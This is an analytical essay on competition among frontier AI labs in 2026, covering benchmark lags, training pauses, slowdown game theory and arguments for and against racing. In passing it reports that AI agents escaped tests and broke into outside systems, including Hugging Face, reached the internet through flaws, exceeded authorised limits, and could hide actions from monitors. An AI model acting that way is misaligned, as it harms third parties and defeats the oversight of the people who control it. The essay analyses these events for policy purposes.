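The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the same tests on different models. In one test, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results do not show that the model could have broken into a well-protected company.

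OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two and three successes means little. The response lag on this measure was therefore 16 days, far too short for OpenAI to have trained the model in response.

OpenAI's decisions about access were more likely a reaction. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists a less restricted version of an existing model, though this expanded an access programme it had started in February. By November both companies had settled on similar arrangements. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved customers. Anthropic sold one model under two names, Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards, for verified organisations (TecAdmin's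 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026)).

Mythos Preview devalued unpatched software and its security measures more than it devalued rival models, so governments had as much reason to respond as OpenAI did. Within days of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had warned the heads of large banks. Although the Trump administration had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use, senior White House officials met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ten days after the announcement.

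By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). The following month, Exame's *OpenAI diz ter superado a Anthropic com novo GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the US government had limited the launch of recent Anthropic models because of safety concerns. The same administration had begun by abolishing reporting requirements, so these steps were a reaction to events. Those events included the arrival of Mythos Preview and a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

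There is less evidence that Chinese developers changed their plans. DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April, too soon after Mythos Preview to be a response. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. DeepSeek's general progress fits a similar lag. Its V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in October, just above the 77.1 per cent that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored almost eight months earlier.

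### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The clearest jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and goal itself. Its score falls if it needs more actions than a person would.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test's games and determines what it remembers between moves. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The earlier records were 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)). These records are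 comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent, and comparing them with its 99.9 per cent exaggerates the jump.

Developers also competed over the harness used to test models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the record. OpenAI responded by rerunning Sol with its own settings, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and claimed that Sol beat Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that its standard approach kept comparisons fair, though The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the test had used an outdated connection to OpenAI's models. Changing how a model is tested takes only days, so OpenAI's rerun was one of the few technical responses in 2026 that could have been a direct reaction to a rival.

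Astra was probably not a response to Opus 5, which came out only six weeks earlier. It was the first model trained on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Construction there began in 2024. OpenAI said it needed more computing capacity before it could offer Astra to a wider public, according to Exame.

Rivals matched Astra's Provider Adapter score within weeks. ARC Prize lists 97.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. ARC Prize does not specify the harness for each score, but the listed scores appear to come from the more generous one, because Astra's entry is close to 100 per cent. The best Chinese score, 5.8 per cent for a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October, was still below Sol's July score with the Standard harness.

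Journalists often described these releases as replies. TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" Anthropic and Google with GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and the Arabic news site Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) uses similar language. But Fable 5.2 had come out only eight days before GPT-6.2. Fable's training data ended in June, more than two months before Astra appeared, so Anthropic had probably settled much of the model's design by then. In September, three companies launched models within two days and one overtook another after five hours, according to the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026). No company can train a model in five hours, but it can hold back a finished one until a rival launches one, which might also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new models on 22 September (Campbell, *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful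 (and cheaper) AI models*, 2026).

Prices are better evidence, because a company can change them overnight. Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Releases also became more frequent. By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three and a half days, compared with 32 earlier in the year, or one about every nine days. This may not mean that the companies were developing models faster, because models, like battleships, are completed months after work on them starts. The count also includes small, cheap models as well as flagships.

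### Comparing the response lags

| Leader's advance | Rival's equivalent | Shared measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's Bard, March 2023 | A chatbot open to the public | 111 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | MMLU | 11 months |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Release of a reasoning model; R1 also matched the full o1 on AIME | 130 days |
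| o1 preview, September 2024 | Meta's Muse Spark, April 2026 | First flagship reasoning model | 19 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The UK institute's simulated attack | 16 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, probably Provider Adapter | 40 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, probably Provider Adapter | 67 days |

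The three shortest lags are all under three months, so they mostly show that the companies were working on similar things at the same time. The longer lags are better evidence of how fast a surprised company can catch up, and they were not consistently shorter for companies with more hardware. DeepSeek had fewer chips than Google or Meta but matched o1 faster than Google matched GPT-4 or Meta produced its own reasoning model. DeepSeek had been working on the right method, while Google and Meta had to reorganise.

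The table includes only companies that already had the hardware to train large models. DeepSeek was also much slower to follow in 2026 than it had been with R1, perhaps because the shortage of chips in China had begun to matter more, or because American companies now revealed less about their methods.

### Whether any of the jumps was discontinuous

An advance can surprise people without breaking the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. The atomic bomb was a large jump by this measure because it held far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

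None of the five AI cases is as clear. Epoch AI's combined Capabilities Index rose faster after about 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and o1 may have contributed to this. The index then continued to rise at a fairly steady rate through Astra's release.

Astra doubled the record score on ARC-AGI-3 in six weeks, which seems to contradict this. But percentages are a poor scale for such comparisons because they bunch up near zero and 100. Dividing the score by the remaining percentage gives the *odds*, which spread out the low and high scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the launch score.

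| Best verified score, Standard harness | Score | Odds | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | 0.005 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 7.78% | 0.084 | 16 times in 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30.16% | 0.43 | 5 times in 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 | 4 times in 6 weeks |

If the odds had kept growing as they did in the spring and early summer, they would have roughly tripled in six weeks. Astra quadrupled them, only slightly faster than that rate. Opus 5 was a more abrupt jump than Astra, although some of its margin came from a harness that discarded Sol's reasoning after each move. The odds are only a rough guide because the score measures efficiency as well as success.

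Work by Zeng and colleagues is further evidence that Astra's ability was not entirely new. In July they built a harness that made existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without the harness and 95 per cent with it. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99 per cent. The researchers reported these scores themselves, worked on games that anyone could study in advance, and used a stronger model or setting to rerun the games that went badly. Even so, older models could evidently do much of the task if someone organised the work for them. ARC Prize noticed Astra turning games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them, so Astra had learned to do on its own roughly what the harness made other models do.

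The evidence from mathematics is less certain. On the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, Astra scored 97.6 per cent, against 87.8 for Fable 5.1 and 83 for Sol (UNIAN's *OpenAI випустила модель GPT-6 Astra, яка наблизила ШІ до людського рівня*). Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is only 9.8 percentage points, but its odds of a correct answer are almost six times as high. The test has only a few dozen problems, so one more mistake would have halved Astra's odds.

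Those who see discontinuities can reply that a combined index hides an important change, because a model might improve steadily at every step of a task and still suddenly become able to finish it. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it finishes about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 96 per cent per step, it finishes about 27 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview fits this pattern fairly well. It completed six more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but the number of finished attacks rose from none to three in ten, which matters more to a bank than the extra steps.

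Whether progress counts as discontinuous therefore depends partly on whether the question is about the models or their effects. A better shared measure might help answer the question about the models. Elbadil reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves in November and proposed that developers track progress by a common measure of how well their models predict text. That measure usually improves smoothly, so it would be a good way to spot a change in the trend but a poor way to detect that a model can suddenly finish a new task.

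### What a leader could do before rivals catch up

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who favour racing China to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) what they would do after winning. He supposes that the United States gets there a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI was possible, see many clues about how to build it and start a national emergency programme. The United States could sabotage or attack the programme, strike a bargain, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and let China catch up. Gwern doubts that any government would sabotage or attack the programme, and he does not accept asking the AGI for ideas as a plan.

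Aschenbrenner gives the most developed answer in Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to speed up military progress so much that a lead of even a few months might be decisive. He argues that the United States should keep a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment. It could then use its power to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons. He says a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

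The leads in 2026 were much shorter than two years. OpenAI led Google by about six weeks on ARC-AGI-3, so it could not have delayed for six months and stayed ahead. The United States as a whole had more time. If it led China by about eight months, as the ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest, a six-month delay would have left it two months ahead. The lead may have been longer on ARC-AGI-3, since no Chinese model had come close to Astra by late November.

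Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win the AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They doubt that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. If they are wrong about that, the lead of a few months that Aschenbrenner describes might be enough. But a government would still have to be willing to use it, which is the part Gwern finds least believable.

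International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted in October that none of the four leading American developers had defined what winning the AI race would mean, even as their chief executives called for it to slow down.

Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI matched the model on the British test after 16 days, but it too could restrict who used its model's most dangerous features. The more important deadline was the arrival of an open-weight equivalent, which anyone could download and nobody could withdraw. If that took six or seven months, defenders had time to fix many of the flaws, though probably not those in old equipment that owners rarely update.

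## Leaders that slowed down in 2026, and what their rivals did

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in the second half of 2026, first because its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, and again because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. The Anadolu news agency reported that Anthropic also suspended some training that summer after Claude models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Neither company gave a rival's advance as its reason.

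| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
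| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September, confirmed on 18 November |

### What OpenAI's pauses covered

*Reinforcement learning* lets a model practise tasks and rewards it for good results. It often gives the model tools and runs the code it writes, so it was the stage of training where an escape was most likely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety rules. Astra had no part in the July incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

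CNA also wrote that OpenAI had paused much of its model development, which makes the halt sound broader than it was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The company's hardware plans continued too. *Pacing our model development*, the OpenAI newsletter that explained the pause, also announced that the company had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio.

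On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The release began two days later, 16 days after the pause was announced. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that executives thought it might mark the arrival of human-level AI.

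The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimated that its monitoring systems use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. Many Astra workloads stayed paused in August until engineers could move them to better-isolated computers. *OpenAI押注Astra*, 董's summary of a TIME article for a Chinese financial website, reports that OpenAI had also stopped a run for another unreleased model after finding a new safety problem. According to the summary, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now considered confidence in safety as much of a bottleneck as computing power.

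OpenAI's September pause was broader but shorter. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on 20 September. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) dates the incident behind it to 2 September, which is probably a misprint. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training without live internet access, a restriction it said would stay until its safeguards improved.

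Three days before the October restart, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called that standard a goal, so the restart does not show that the company had met it.

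OpenAI delayed a product rather than training when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. By the time that paper was published, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers had waited at most about seven weeks past the start of October for a newer model.

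All of these pauses were voluntary. The chips and training methods were ready, but OpenAI's research systems did not meet the standard the company had set itself for some of its planned work. That makes the pauses a little like redesign gaps.

### Whether rivals gained

Competitors kept releasing models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to the Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac. Bloomberg reported an experimental DeepSeek model on 21 August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its own suspension and launched Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training.

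These releases are poor evidence that rivals took advantage of the pauses, because models that came out so soon were probably already in development. A rival that took advantage of a pause would have brought a launch forward, bought more computing power than planned or started a larger training run than planned. There is no public record of any company doing so because a competitor had paused.

A rival could still have gained without changing its plans. If the August pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, Google would have matched Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 after 54 days without the pause, instead of 40. Two weeks is probably close to the most Google could have gained on this measure, because much of OpenAI's research continued during the pause. The two halts lasted 25 days in all. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, as Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency implies, it grows by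 a factor of about 1.3 in 25 days. A difference that small would be hard to see in benchmark scores, and the halts were too short for many unused chips to pile up.

Few if any rivals appear to have held back because OpenAI had. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles and said their release schedules might diverge while both were preparing to go public. Anthropic did disclose a suspension on 31 August, but it covered particular training environments and followed Anthropic's own incidents. Meta also delayed a Muse model, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns about the model, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

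### The replies to Amodei

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

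Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk also expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Earlier, in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, and President Trump rejected new restrictions.

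Support for the essay did not produce an agreement to slow down. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as a voluntary arrangement for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It set no limit on training. Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, but neither promised to build less. According to IANS, the White House later directed AI firms to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, some involving government websites.

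### How two firms might slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* asks when two competing firms would slow down without a government making them. The model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. It can change speed at any time.
2. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The firms can't hurry it.
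3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.
4. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because a model that has already gone beyond safety stays dangerous until safety catches up.

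Suppose the risk is a constant λ per period whenever capability is past the safe level, and two equal firms start exactly at that level. If both *pace*, meaning they advance only as fast as safety, each earns a total worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), in units of its starting profit. If both race, each earns 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Racing makes profits grow faster, but the risk acts as an extra discount on future profits. Both firms earn more by pacing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

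That doesn't guarantee the firms will pace. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth and still suffers from its rival's progress, so racing remains the best reply to a rival that always races until λ passes a higher threshold, (1 − g)α. With the paper's illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. In between, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a public appeal such as Amodei's might help by changing expectations.

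So far, each firm can see the other's progress. The paper then assumes that a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a lag of L periods. Capability also brings profit and risk only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly breaks a joint slowdown can therefore race for L periods before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

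The table works this out for a risk of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3. Keeping to the slowdown is worth 0.400.

| Lag before the rival sees | Lead gained in secret | Value of breaking the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.364 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.380 |
| 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.436 |

If the lag is longer than about 0.27 periods, a firm gains by cheating. The lag matters only in this middle range of risk. If λ is below 0.5, the slowdown fails even with a very short lag, and if λ is above 1, the fear of disaster sustains it however long the lag. Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at any lag.

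This is an argument for Amodei's first step, since evaluators inside a company could report on models before their release. Without such reports, a rival that had joined OpenAI's September pause out of solidarity would have waited 22 days to learn that it had ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

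The model's weakest assumption for 2026 is that a disaster hurts both firms. The year's incidents harmed outside organisations and embarrassed the company responsible, but its competitors lost little. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each had a private reason to stop, and their rivals had less reason to join them. The model also leaves out a third firm that could keep going while the other two paced. But it assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it affects their own profits. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain than the model suggests.

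### The case for racing

Those who want the United States to race usually argue that if China builds superintelligence first, American restraint will only have put the technology in the hands of an authoritarian government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

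Supporters can still care about safety. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants to use part of an American lead to work on it. They also doubt that anyone could check whether China was keeping to a treaty. Even if everyone kept to a slowdown, it would postpone any medical and economic benefits.

In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. His 2026 essay does not necessarily contradict this, since companies within the leading country could slow down together and still stay ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's pauses don't test the argument for racing either. They delayed the company by at most 25 days, while the American lead over China was about eight months on one measure, so they were the kind of delay for safety that Aschenbrenner thinks a lead should be used for.

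### Why racing might defeat its own aim

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind this case and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Three dangers follow:

- *War.* If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, then that power has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A racing country avoids this only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can hide the project, or if its rivals think they can still win. The first contradicts the assumptions. The second is unlikely for something that needs so much equipment, and the third means that the race is close and may be lost.
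- *Loss of control.* A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which is when control would be hardest, and competition leaves less time to work on it.
- *Concentration of power.* Whoever controlled such a system would have as great an advantage at home as abroad. An American project could destroy the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

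They conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma* rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The invented numbers below show how one country would rank the outcomes.

| This country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 1 |
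| Races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than one half. Inspections raise p, which is why the authors think cooperation is achievable.

The argument is strong against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage, but much weaker against those who expect AI to improve armies and economies gradually, because then no single project would be worth a war. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They are less convincing on verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but in 2026 the most capable models were commercial products, and OpenAI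 trained Astra in the kind of data centre that also serves customers.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the country that starts a race may lose it. They also warn that, because AI is hard to count, two governments might go to war with both expecting to win, and a country might not know how weak it was if an enemy had secretly entered its networks. They don't think China appears intent on racing to superintelligence yet. If so, an American race could create the rival it was meant to beat. But if China does intend to race, a United States that held back would be relying on restraint that does not exist. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on evidence about Chinese intentions.

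### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They thought the danger of attack could create stability. A state might begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear and put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

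The comparison with nuclear weapons is the easiest part to criticise. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds and must guess which training run is the dangerous one. If the saboteur learned of a three-month run 22 days after it started, as outsiders learned of OpenAI's restart, about a quarter of the time to stop it would be gone. Once the run is over, the owner can copy the model to other sites within hours.

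Sabotage may also delay a rival too briefly. Destroying a data centre leaves the other side with its researchers, its methods and a new reason to hide the next one, just as seizing the German fleet would have left Germany with its shipyards. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attacker might expect a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons not to escalate, which makes the strike more tempting, and more dangerous if the attacker is wrong. A defender of the proposal can answer that the threat doesn't have to be certain to work, as long as it makes a secret rush to build superintelligence look like a bad investment. That is more plausible for a project that needs one enormous site than for one that can spread its work over many.

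### What outsiders could check in 1906 and in 2026

Britain cut its orders for new capital ships from 1906 to 1908. The cuts lasted three annual budgets, far longer than any slowdown by OpenAI, and were easier to verify because Parliament voted the money in public and a foreign attaché could see whether a ship was being built. Germany chose to build faster anyway, so knowing that a rival has slowed down is not enough to make a country do the same.

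In 2026 outsiders could see data centres and released models, but they had to rely on the companies to learn which training runs had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, did get inside access to OpenAI for a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

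In 1909, Tirpitz refused proposed shipyard inspections to protect his designs. The inspections were an earlier version of embedding evaluators in AI companies, which also worry about revealing their methods. An evaluator may have to see some of those methods to detect a secret training run.
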